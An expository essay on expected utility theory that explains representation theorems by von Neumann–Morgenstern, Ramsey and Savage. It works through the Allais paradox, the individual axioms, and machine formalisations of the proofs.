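# Representation theorems for expected utility, and whether a rational agent can deliberately deviate from it

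## Preferences, utility and two ways of deviating

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit with what the agent wants and believes. According to expected utility theory, its standard form, a rational agent facing uncertainty prefers the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. The agent may care about money, friendship or the welfare of strangers, and the theory requires only that her preferences among risky options be consistent with one another. Economists also use the theory to predict what people do, but the dispute here is about what people ought to do, which a failed prediction does not settle.

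For a long time, defenders of expected utility theory took the values of outcomes as given and worked out from them which options to prefer. In the twentieth century Frank Ramsey, then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, then Leonard Savage reversed the order. They started from preferences and proved that if these satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the preferred option always has the higher probability-weighted average. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. Whether a rational agent who understands such a theorem could still deliberately deviate from expected utility theory depends on what counts as deviating.

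### Preferences, lotteries and acts

A preference relation is an agent's ranking of options. The notation A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, she strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, she is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B.

Economists and philosophers often disagree about what this relation describes. Many economists identify preference with choice, so that preferring A to B means picking A when B is also on offer. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, which explains the choice and is distinct from it. Half of the question about deviation depends on which of these views is adopted.

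Options lead to outcomes, which are the results the agent cares about, and it is usually uncertain which outcome will follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), distinguishes two kinds of uncertain option. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. For example, a ticket might carry a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. An act yields an outcome that depends on which state of the world is true, without stated probabilities. For example, cracking one more egg into an omelette gives the cook a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten.

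A utility function u gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* works through the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather (utility 5). Without it, she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it does not (utility 10).

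EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

She should take the umbrella.

### Rankings and scales

Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for being dry and encumbered, 2 for being wet, and 8 for being dry and unencumbered. The ranking of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The advice therefore reverses, from taking the umbrella to leaving it.

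The relative size of the gaps has changed. Leaving the umbrella is better exactly when the gap between the best and middle outcomes is more than one and a half times the gap between the middle and worst. In the original numbers, both gaps are 5. In the altered numbers, they are 4 and 2, so the upper gap is twice the lower one and the walker should leave the umbrella.

So a ranking alone is not enough. Numbers that record only an order form an ordinal scale. On Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, for example, topaz has an 8 and talc a 1 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Expected utility needs an interval scale, such as temperature, on which the sizes of differences can be compared. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, preserves these comparisons. The rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 20°C,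 and the rise from 50°F to 86°F is likewise twice the rise from 50°F to 68°F. The claim that 20°C is "twice as hot" as 10°C does not hold after conversion, because the zero point is a convention.

Utilities behave in the same way. Multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant changes no comparison of expected utilities. Doubling the walker's original utilities and adding 3 gives expected utilities of 13 for taking the umbrella and 11 for leaving it, so taking it is still better. Decision theorists say that such a utility function is "unique up to positive affine transformation". The scale therefore doesn't support the claim that an outcome with utility 10 is twice as good as one with utility 5.

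An agent's preferences among lotteries can show how far apart outcomes are on her utility scale, which her ranking of sure outcomes cannot. If she would give up a middling holiday only for a lottery with a very high chance of her favourite one, the middling holiday is close to the favourite on that scale.

### What a representation theorem claims

The simplest representation theorem concerns rankings alone. If an agent's preferences over finitely many options are complete (of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C), then some ordinal utility function represents them. One such function scores each option by the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as, so A scores no lower. If A is strictly better than B, A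 scores higher, because A's count also includes A itself and B's does not.

Theorems about expected utility have the same shape and a stronger conclusion. For lotteries, the general form is this: if a preference relation satisfies the axioms, there is a utility function u, unique up to positive affine transformation, such that

L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if EU(L₁) ≥ EU(L₂)

For acts, which come without given probabilities, the strongest theorems also derive a single probability function from the preferences. The usual axioms for lotteries are completeness, transitivity, a continuity condition and independence. Independence, which matters most in what follows, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers.

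Such a theorem establishes that an agent's preferences have a certain pattern, without requiring her to calculate or have any numbers in mind. To conclude that people ought to maximise expected utility, one must also assume that the axioms are requirements of rationality, which is a contested philosophical claim. The converse of the theorem also holds, so preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if an expected utility function represents them. If no such function fits someone's preferences, she has broken at least one axiom.

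### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous example of such preferences in 1952 and published it the next year. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin 2019) reports that the original prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, though the example is now usually given in dollars. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* presents the dollar version as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The names of the four options below are only for convenience.

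| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | | | |
| Sure | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| **Second choice** | | | |
| Eleven | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Ten | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

The first choice is between $1 million for certain (Sure) and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (Mixed). The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million (Eleven) and a 10% chance of $5 million (Ten). Eleven and Ten both pay nothing otherwise.

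Many people take Sure in the first choice and Ten in the second. A 1% risk of getting nothing doesn't seem worth taking when they could have a fortune for certain. In the second choice, nothing is by far the most likely result whichever option they take, so giving up one chance in a hundred seems worthwhile for a prize five times as large.

Yet no utility function fits both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

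Sure ≻ Mixed requires u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0), and hence **0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0)**.

Ten ≻ Eleven requires 0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0), and hence **0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1)**.

The two conclusions contradict each other. The only step in deriving them was to subtract 0.89·u(1) from both sides of one inequality and 0.89·u(0) from both sides of the other. These terms correspond to tickets 1–89, on which the two options in each choice pay the same. Without that column of the table, the two choices are identical. Under independence, a shared column should make no difference, so anyone who prefers Sure to Mixed should prefer Eleven to Ten. Someone who takes Sure and Ten has let the shared column affect their choices.

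Expected utility theory can explain ordinary caution about money, but not the Allais pattern. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers £100 for sure to a 20% chance of £1,000, although the lottery pays £200 on average. If extra money means less to her the more she has, so that £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4, then the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sure sum has 1. Her preference therefore maximises expected utility. The Allais pattern contradicts the theory whatever utilities its three prizes have. It doesn't depend on vast prizes either, since the same textbook builds it from £1,000 and £1,200.

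### Choosing against one's ranking and breaking an axiom

"Deviating from expected utility" could mean two different things. An agent might choose against her ranking, which means that her preferences fit all the axioms but she picks an option she ranks below another available one. The walker who prefers to take the umbrella but leaves it at home does this. Or an agent might break an axiom, which means that she has preferences no expected utility function represents and acts on them faithfully. The Allais pattern is usually read this second way: the person who takes Sure and then Ten gets what she prefers both times.

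An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone's preferences violate independence or her choice departs from her preferences. Mongin points out that the Allais argument presumes that people's choices match their preferences. Suppose someone prefers Sure to Mixed and Eleven to Ten, as independence requires. If she chooses Sure but then takes Ten on an impulse, an observer would record the Allais pattern even though her preferences satisfy independence.

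Whether a rational agent can deliberately choose against her own ranking depends partly on what preference is. If preference is just choice, no agent can do so, rational or not, because whatever she picks counts as what she preferred. Thoma gives this as one reason why philosophers usually reject the economists' definition. If preference is a judgement, an agent can choose against her ranking, and doing so looks like ordinary weakness of will. It is harder to make sense of her doing so deliberately and for a good reason. A good reason for taking the lower-ranked option would seem to be a reason for ranking it higher, and once she ranks it higher, she is no longer choosing against her ranking.

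An agent can certainly break an axiom, but whether doing so is rational is an open question. No representation theorem can answer it, because the axioms are the theorem's premises. We can show an Allais chooser algebraically that she is not an expected utility maximiser, but she may reply that she never set out to be one. The philosopher Lara Buchak asks what people who systematically violate the theory are doing, and whether they are taking the means to their ends in a rationally permissible way.

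The two kinds of deviation also look different depending on what one takes utility to be. Constructivists hold that utility is only a numerical summary of preferences. On this view, as Thoma explains, telling an agent to maximise expected utility adds nothing to telling her to obey the axioms and act on her preferences, and an agent who breaks the axioms has no utility function whose expectation she could fail to maximise. Realists hold that utility is a state of the agent, such as the strength of a desire, which exists whether or not her preferences satisfy the axioms. They can say that an agent with Allais preferences has utilities but does not rank options by their expected utility, and then ask whether she should.

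Theorists disagree about whether breaking an axiom can be rational. Savage and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa held that the axioms bind every rational agent, so the Allais pattern is a mistake to correct. Allais, who presented the pattern as the choice of prudent and rational people, and later Buchak hold that an agent may reasonably care about how an option's good and bad outcomes are spread, and not only about their average. Other critics point to cases where the evidence fixes no single probability, or where the agent has no settled view of how two options compare. They argue that rationality does not require her to behave as if she had precise numbers in these cases. Some defenders of expected utility deny that the Allais chooser has broken an axiom. They argue that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is a worse outcome than merely winning nothing, and that a utility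 function can fit her preferences once the two are listed as separate outcomes.

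## Building utility when the probabilities are known

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved their representation theorem for lotteries, where the agent already knows the probabilities. They set out the axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added the proof in the 1947 edition. The proof builds a utility function from the agent's preferences, one outcome at a time, which shows what each axiom contributes and which step fails for someone with Allais preferences.

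The construction relies on mixing lotteries. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αA + (1 − α)B gives the agent lottery A with probability α and lottery B otherwise. A lottery's prizes may also be lotteries, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a 40% chance of a banana and a 60% chance of an even gamble between a million dollars and death. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 40% chance of the banana, 30% of the million and 30% of death, and the theorem treats the two descriptions as one lottery. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025) makes them the same by definition, since it defines a lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent who enjoys the suspense of a two-stage draw and would pay extra for it.

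### The four axioms

| Axiom | Requirement, for all lotteries A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then B ∼ αA + (1 − α)C for some α strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | A ≽ B if and only if αA + (1 − α)C ≽ αB + (1 − α)C, for every α above 0 and up to 1 |

The completeness axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or consider them equally good. Someone breaks it if they cannot say whether an ascetic monk's life is better or worse than a happy libertine's, but don't consider the two equally good either. Li concedes that the axiom idealises how people compare options, and some theorists think it can be rational to break it.

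Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Warren Quinn's puzzle about a "self-torturer", a man attached to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds an electric shock too small to notice and pays him $10,000, and he can never turn the dial back. At every setting he may prefer to go one step higher. But setting 1,000 is agony, and he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with $10 million. No utility function fits these preferences, because each setting would need a higher number than the one before, and the last would need a lower number than the first.

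Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would not accept even the smallest chance of one in exchange for ordinary goods. It also rules out outcomes so good that the agent would not give up even the smallest chance of one for ordinary goods.

Independence rules out the Allais pattern. Let Gamble be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Sure and Mixed differ only in an 11% chance, which yields $1 million in Sure and Gamble in Mixed. Eleven and Ten also differ only in an 11% chance, which yields $1 million in Eleven and Gamble in Ten. Someone who chooses Sure and then Ten prefers $1 million to Gamble in the first pair and Gamble to $1 million in the second, but independence requires the same preference in both.

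### Four holidays

Suppose an agent ranks four holidays, with Paris the best, a remote village the worst, and Rome and Lisbon in between. (Li uses all of these except Lisbon.) The construction starts by giving Paris a utility of 1 and the village a utility of 0.

To find the utility of Rome, we ask her to compare Rome for certain with a lottery that gives her Paris with some probability and the village otherwise. Decision analysts call this a standard gamble. If Paris is nearly certain, she takes the lottery, and if the village is nearly certain, she takes Rome. By continuity, she is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 70% for Rome and 40% for Lisbon, then Rome has a utility of 0.7 and Lisbon 0.4.

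So far the numbers only record her answers to two questions. What makes them useful is that they settle other choices too. Suppose someone offers her a coin toss between Rome and Lisbon, or else a 60% chance of Paris with the village otherwise. The axioms fix her preference in four steps:

½ Rome + ½ Lisbon

∼ ½ (0.7 Paris + 0.3 village) + ½ Lisbon

∼ ½ (0.7 Paris + 0.3 village) + ½ (0.4 Paris + 0.6 village)

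= 0.55 Paris + 0.45 village

≺ 0.60 Paris + 0.40 village

The first step replaces Rome with the lottery that she considers equally good. Independence permits this because the other half of the coin toss stays the same. The second step does the same for Lisbon. The third only calculates the overall chance of Paris, which is half of 70% plus half of 40%, or 55%. In the fourth, she prefers a 60% chance of Paris to a 55% chance because Paris is the best outcome. Transitivity joins the steps, so she prefers the 60% chance of Paris to the coin toss. Expected utility gives the same answer, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is less than 0.6.

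### The proof in general

The fourth step assumed that a larger chance of Paris is always better. This follows from independence. If the agent prefers Paris to the village, independence implies that she prefers any chance of Paris, with the village otherwise, to the village alone. She therefore prefers a ticket with a 60% chance of Paris to the village. A 40% chance of Paris is the same lottery as a two-thirds chance of getting that ticket and a one-third chance of the village. Since she prefers the ticket to the village, independence implies that she also prefers it to this mixture, which is the 40% chance.

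Continuity, as the table states it, supplies a matching chance directly. Many textbooks assume only that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse, so they need a short argument to get an exact match. The matching chance is the lower limit of the chances of Paris that make the lottery better than Rome. If the lottery at that limit were better than Rome, continuity would provide a smaller chance of Paris that was also better, so the limit would not be the lower limit. If the lottery were worse than Rome, continuity would provide a larger chance that was also worse, and the range would have to start higher up. By completeness, she must therefore be indifferent. There is only one matching chance, because two different chances of Paris are never equally good.

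For any finite set of outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is a best and a worst. If the agent is indifferent between these two, she is indifferent between all lotteries, and a utility of 0 for everything represents her preferences. Otherwise each outcome x has a single matching chance of the best outcome, which becomes u(x). Now take a lottery that gives x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and replace its outcomes one by one with their matching lotteries. At the end only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the chance of the best is

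p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

This is the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery is therefore as good as a ticket whose chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility. Since a ticket with a higher chance is better, L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if EU(L₁) ≥ EU(L₂).

The construction fails for the Allais chooser at the replacement step. She may have a definite matching chance for $1 million on its own. But she prefers $1 million to Gamble when choosing between them outright, and reverses that preference when each comes with an 89% chance of nothing. Her preference between two prizes on their own therefore does not determine her preference between them inside a larger lottery. A standard gamble would still produce numbers for her, but we could not use them to predict her choices elsewhere.

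Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, remove every axiom except independence and then add the others back to show how much of the theorem comes from independence. Independence alone yields a kind of expected utility, but with many utility functions, arranged in groups. A is at least as good as B when every group contains at least one function that gives A an expected utility at least as high as B's.

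For example, an agent might have one utility function for comfort, one for cost and one for interest, and follow the majority of the three, so that the groups are the three possible pairs. Her preferences satisfy completeness, continuity and independence, but they can form a cycle, as majority votes sometimes do. If she keeps transitivity and gives up completeness, she may need a set of functions that must all agree before she prefers one option to another. Averaging by probability thus comes from independence, and adding the other three axioms ensures that one function is enough.

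### What the numbers can and cannot tell us

The choice of 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes was arbitrary. To see how much freedom remains, suppose that u and v both represent the same preferences, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. Write b for the best outcome and w for the worst. If x is exactly as good as a chance α of b and w otherwise, then both functions must give x the expected utility of that lottery:

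u(x) = u(w) + α·[u(b) − u(w)]

v(x) = v(w) + α·[v(b) − v(w)]

The same α appears in both lines because it comes from the agent's preferences. Solving the first line for α and putting the result into the second gives

v(x) = k·u(x) + c, where k = [v(b) − v(w)] / [u(b) − u(w)] and c = v(w) − k·u(w)

Both functions rank b above w, so k is positive. Any two utility functions for the same preferences therefore differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Once we choose the utilities of two outcomes of unequal value, the agent's preferences determine all the others.

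Li's paper breaks this rule by mistake. Li rescales the holiday utilities by multiplying by 4 and adding 1, which gives the village 1 and Paris 5. Rome should then get 4 × 0.7 + 1 = 3.8, but the paper gives 3.5. That puts Rome only 62.5% of the way from the village to Paris, so an agent with these utilities would swap Rome for a 65% chance of Paris and a 35% chance of the village, while the original agent would not.

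Every permitted change of scale preserves the ratio of one difference in utility to another. In the example, the gaps between Lisbon and Rome and between Rome and Paris are both 0.3. The correct rescaling gives Lisbon, Rome and Paris utilities of 2.6, 3.8 and 5, so the gaps are again equal. The equal gaps correspond to her indifference between Rome for certain and a coin toss between Paris and Lisbon.

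The zero point is a convention, as it is for temperature, so the village's 0 does not mean that a holiday there is worthless. The ratio between two utilities also depends on the scale. Rome has 1.75 times the utility of Lisbon on the first scale and about 1.46 times on the second.

Comparisons between people fail for a related reason. Suppose that a trip to Rome would raise Alice's utility from 0.4 to 0.7 and Bob's from 0.4 to 0.6. Alice's gain is larger on these scales, but multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 10 would represent his preferences equally well and make his gain 2, compared with her 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens treating Alice's 10 as equal to Bob's 10 to treating an A in differential equations as equal to an A in basket weaving. Giving everyone's best outcome a 1 and worst outcome a 0 doesn't help, because it assigns the same range to people who care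 very little about what happens as to people who care a great deal. To compare Alice and Bob, we would need another fact about them, such as how strongly each desires the trip or how much good it would do them.

### Giving up continuity

Hara and colleagues describe continuity as a regularity condition and the other three axioms as forms of rationality. They also call continuity "empirically untestable". No finite number of refused risks can refute it, because the agent might still accept a smaller risk that nobody has offered her.

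The best-known objection to continuity involves a risk of death. Let A be gaining a penny, B gaining nothing and C dying. Nearly everyone prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity then implies that the agent would accept some small enough chance of death in return for a penny. Many people's first reaction is that no chance would be small enough, and that it isn't irrational to say so.

Defenders of the continuity axiom usually reply that people often make such trades. They cross a busy road to buy something slightly cheaper, or drive across town for a meal they could have cooked at home. The axiom also places no limit on how small the chance of death may be. If someone accepts a penny only when the risk of death is below one in a trillion, then on her utility scale the gap between death and gaining nothing is about a trillion times the gap between gaining nothing and gaining a penny. Expected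 utility theory allows a ratio of that size, because continuity excludes only infinite ratios.

Still, an agent could always choose the lottery with the lower chance of death, and consider the penny only when the chances are exactly equal. Such preferences are called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. They are complete and transitive. They also satisfy independence, since mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks every difference between them by the same factor.

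But no utility function represents these preferences. If the penny has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the expected utility of a lottery between them is the probability of getting the penny. She prefers gaining nothing for certain to every such lottery that carries some risk of death, so the utility of gaining nothing must be higher than every number below 1, and therefore at least 1. Yet she also prefers the penny to gaining nothing, so that utility must be below 1, which is a contradiction.

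Even so, very little of the theory is lost, because two utility functions in a fixed order describe this agent completely. The first gives 1 to both ways of staying alive and 0 to death, and the second gives 1 to the penny and 0 to everything else. She maximises the expected value of the first and uses the second to break ties. Hara and colleagues credit Hausner and Wendel (1952) with working out the general version of the theorem without continuity. With finitely many outcomes, an ordered list of utility functions always describes an agent who satisfies the other axioms.

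The defenders' reply shows that hardly anyone lives like this. Almost any two real options differ at least slightly in the risk of death, so the agent's second function would almost never affect her choice, and she would give up everything else she cares about for a one-in-a-trillion improvement in her chance of survival. That is a good reason not to want such preferences, but it does not show that they are inconsistent. Someone who breaks continuity in this way still averages by probability at every level, so, unlike the Allais chooser, she is not influenced by a part that two lotteries share.

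### Checking the proof by machine

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or stated assumptions. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalised the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle, including the result that the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient. Li (2025) did the same kind of work in another proof assistant, Lean 4.

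Work of this kind forces an author to write down details that textbooks leave to the reader. Li splits independence into a clause for strict preference and a clause for indifference, then proves that together they are equivalent to the usual "if and only if" version. The proof relies on completeness, because the step from "A is not at least as good as B" to "B is strictly better" is valid only if the agent can compare the two. Li also has to treat the agent who is indifferent between all outcomes as a separate case. For her, a standard gamble with any chance of the "best" outcome is exactly as good as every other outcome, so the gamble gives no single number.

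Li's continuity axiom, as printed, contains a mistake. It says that if A ≽ B ≽ C and A ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C, with both weights above zero, is strictly better than B. But B can be A itself, and the axiom then requires a mixture of A and something worse to be better than A, which independence makes impossible. So the printed axioms hold only for an agent with no strict preferences. The paper reports checking that ordinary expected utility preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the code it prints tests only independence, and a test of continuity would have failed.

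The axiom is easily repaired by requiring A ≻ B ≻ C and treating outcomes that tie with the best or the worst separately in the proof. The theorem itself still holds. A machine check confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and it can do so even when almost no agent could satisfy them. The printed code also doesn't prove the whole theorem. It defines the utility function and proves some of its properties, but the final replacement argument appears only in ordinary mathematical prose. A function that should compute utilities from preferences is a placeholder that gives every outcome 0.

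Li has since caught the same kind of error in a related project. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action and the Wakker–Debreu–Koopmans*, formalised a different family of representation theorems, for options with several attributes. When they tried one of their intermediate assumptions on a simple example, it turned out to be too strong, so they weakened it. They also stress that a theorem with a clean report from the proof assistant can still have assumptions, but all of them appear in its statement, where a reader can examine them.

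## Building probability and utility together from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction works because the agent knows the chances, but in most decisions she doesn't. A patient considering surgery has to judge for herself how likely it is to succeed, so her preference depends on her beliefs as well as her values. An observer who sees only the preference has to separate the two.

Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage, and Ethan Bolker with Richard Jeffrey found three ways to derive both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences, without knowing either in advance. Suppose she prefers a ticket that pays for a holiday in Paris if it rains on Saturday, and nothing otherwise, to a certain holiday in Rome. She may think rain very likely, or she may like Paris far more than Rome. The task looks circular because we could work out her probabilities from the tickets she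 accepts if we knew her utilities, but to work out her utilities with standard gambles we would need to know her probabilities.

### Ramsey: a coin and four outcomes

Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, described his method in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". It begins with a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half. The proposition must be "ethically neutral", meaning that she doesn't care for its own sake whether it is true. How a particular coin lands is probably neutral for her, but whether her mother recovers from an illness is not.

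Take two outcomes that she does not consider equally good, such as Paris and the remote village of the earlier example, and offer her a choice of bets:

Paris if heads, village if tails

village if heads, Paris if tails

If she thought heads more likely, she would choose the bet that gives her Paris on heads. If she is indifferent, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Writing p for her degree of belief in heads, her indifference means that

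p·u(Paris) + (1 − p)·u(village) = p·u(village) + (1 − p)·u(Paris)

which simplifies to (2p − 1)·[u(Paris) − u(village)] = 0. The two holidays differ in utility, so p = ½. This algebra gives tails a weight of 1 − p. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out, the definition therefore presupposes that her degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1.

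The coin can now measure differences in value. Suppose she is indifferent between "a if heads, d if tails" and "b if heads, c if tails". Then

½·u(a) + ½·u(d) = ½·u(b) + ½·u(c), and hence u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d)

The step from b up to a is as large as the step from d up to c. If b and c are the same outcome, it lies halfway between a and d. So if Rome for certain is as good to her as Paris on heads and Lisbon on tails, Rome is halfway between Lisbon and Paris. We can then look for outcomes halfway between those, and so on, until the scale is as fine as we like. Ramsey's axioms guarantee that there are enough outcomes to do this.

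Once the outcomes have utilities, her bets reveal her other degrees of belief. Let Paris, Rome, Lisbon and the village have utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, as before. If she is indifferent between Lisbon for certain and a ticket that gives her Paris if the opposition wins the election and the village if it loses, then she believes to degree 0.4 that the opposition will win. In general, if b for certain is as good as "a if q, c otherwise", then

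P(q) = [u(b) − u(c)] / [u(a) − u(c)]

These are her betting odds, measured in utility instead of money. Ramsey wanted to avoid money because an extra pound is worth less to people the more pounds they have.

The ratio must be the same whichever prizes we use. If her degree of belief is 0.4, then a ticket for Rome if the opposition wins and Lisbon if it loses should be as good as an outcome with utility 0.52. If she instead values the ticket the same as an outcome with utility 0.6, it implies a degree of belief of two thirds, and no single number represents her belief. Ramsey has to assume that this does not happen. The proposition q need not be neutral, but if she cares who wins, the description of each prize has to include the election result.

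A neutral proposition is harder to find than it seems. For the coin to qualify, the agent must value equally any two possible worlds that differ only in how it lands, and a superstitious agent might not. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a new one that doesn't use ethical neutrality.

### Savage's acts and axioms

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Richard Bradley (2015) thinks that Ramsey's treatment is in many ways better than later ones, but that modern decision theory descends from Savage. Savage, an American statistician, published his theorem in a 1954 book, which he revised as *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). In his theory, states are facts that the agent cannot control, and an act is formally a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

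In Savage's omelette example, mentioned earlier, five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Break into bowl** | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| **Break into saucer** | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| **Throw away** | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

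If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage adds states until each act has a definite outcome in every state. This example would need four states, since the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not ruin the rest.

The theorem requires her to rank far more than these three acts. The table contains six different outcomes, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to assign an outcome to each of the two states. One of the 36 gives her a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and wastes five good eggs if it is fine. No cook could perform this act, but her preferences must cover it. Bradley lists this requirement as an extra axiom, P0, alongside Savage's own axioms.

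| Purpose | Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking acts | P0 | Every assignment of outcomes to states is an act |
| | P1 | Preferences among acts are complete and transitive |
| Judging acts event by event | P2, the sure-thing principle | States in which two acts give the same outcome do not affect the choice between them |
| | P3 | If one outcome is better than another, it is also better given any event that the agent doesn't consider virtually impossible |
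| Comparing likelihoods | P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize |
| | P5 | She is not indifferent between all acts |
| Obtaining numbers | P6 | If g ≻ h, then for any outcome x she can divide the states into finitely many events so that replacing what either act gives on any one of them with x still leaves g ≻ h |

P2 lets us define what an agent prefers supposing that an event B happens. We alter two acts so that they give the same outcomes outside B and see which she prefers. P2 guarantees that her preference is the same whichever shared outcomes we use. P3 requires her to rank outcomes the same way whichever event she supposes. Savage also has a seventh axiom, which he needs only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

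### From bets to probabilities, and then to utilities

Savage offers an agent a bet to find out which of two events she considers more likely. In his example, she has a brown egg and a white egg, and we promise her a dollar if the one she bets on turns out to be good. Whatever happens, we will swap both eggs for two that are certainly good. If she bets on the brown egg, she considers it more likely to be good than the white one. The swap ensures that she has no stake in the eggs apart from the dollar. Ramsey's coin has to be neutral for the same reason.

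P4 makes this test reliable by requiring her to choose the same egg whether the prize is a dollar or a penny. If she switched, her guess would reveal little. Savage concedes that someone might switch, because a penny is not worth careful thought. He deals with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

We also learn only a little from each real choice. If a man who feels hot chooses a swim over a shower or a beer, we don't learn which of the other two he prefers, and we can't ask him to choose again once he has his swim. Savage reports a solution by the statistician W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three, we draw two at random, and he gets the one he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank them truthfully.

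The resulting comparisons behave like comparisons of probability. Suppose she would rather bet on B than on C. Now change both bets so that they also pay the prize if D happens, where D is an event incompatible with both B and C. The two bets have the same outcome as each other on D both before and after the change, so by P2 she still prefers the first. Hence "B or D" is more likely than "C or D" exactly when B is more likely than C. Anyone whose preference reverses at this step, as many people's do with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, has no such likelihood ranking.

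We can use coin tosses to turn her ranking of events into numerical probabilities. Suppose she tosses a coin ten times and considers all 1,024 possible sequences equally likely. If rain tomorrow seems more likely to her than any 307 of the sequences taken together, but less likely than any 308, then its probability lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or between about 0.2998 and 0.3008. Twenty tosses narrow this range to less than a millionth, and as the number of tosses grows, the range shrinks toward a single number.

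The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had assumed that the world can be divided into any number of equally likely events. P6 implies this, but Savage thought it easier to accept because it doesn't mention equal likelihood. The agent only has to believe that if she tosses a coin of her choosing enough times, each possible sequence of results will be too unlikely to change the preference in question. From this he proves that she can divide the world into any number of nearly equal events, so nearly equal that no group of them is more likely than a group with one more member. He then gets the probabilities by counting those events.

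P6 is the counterpart of the continuity axiom for lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers a penny to nothing but would not risk death for it, however small the risk. She violates P6, because replacing the penny with death on any event she considers possible would reverse her preference. P6 also requires infinitely many states. The omelette table has only two, so the theorem applies to it only as part of a larger world with unlimited coin tosses.

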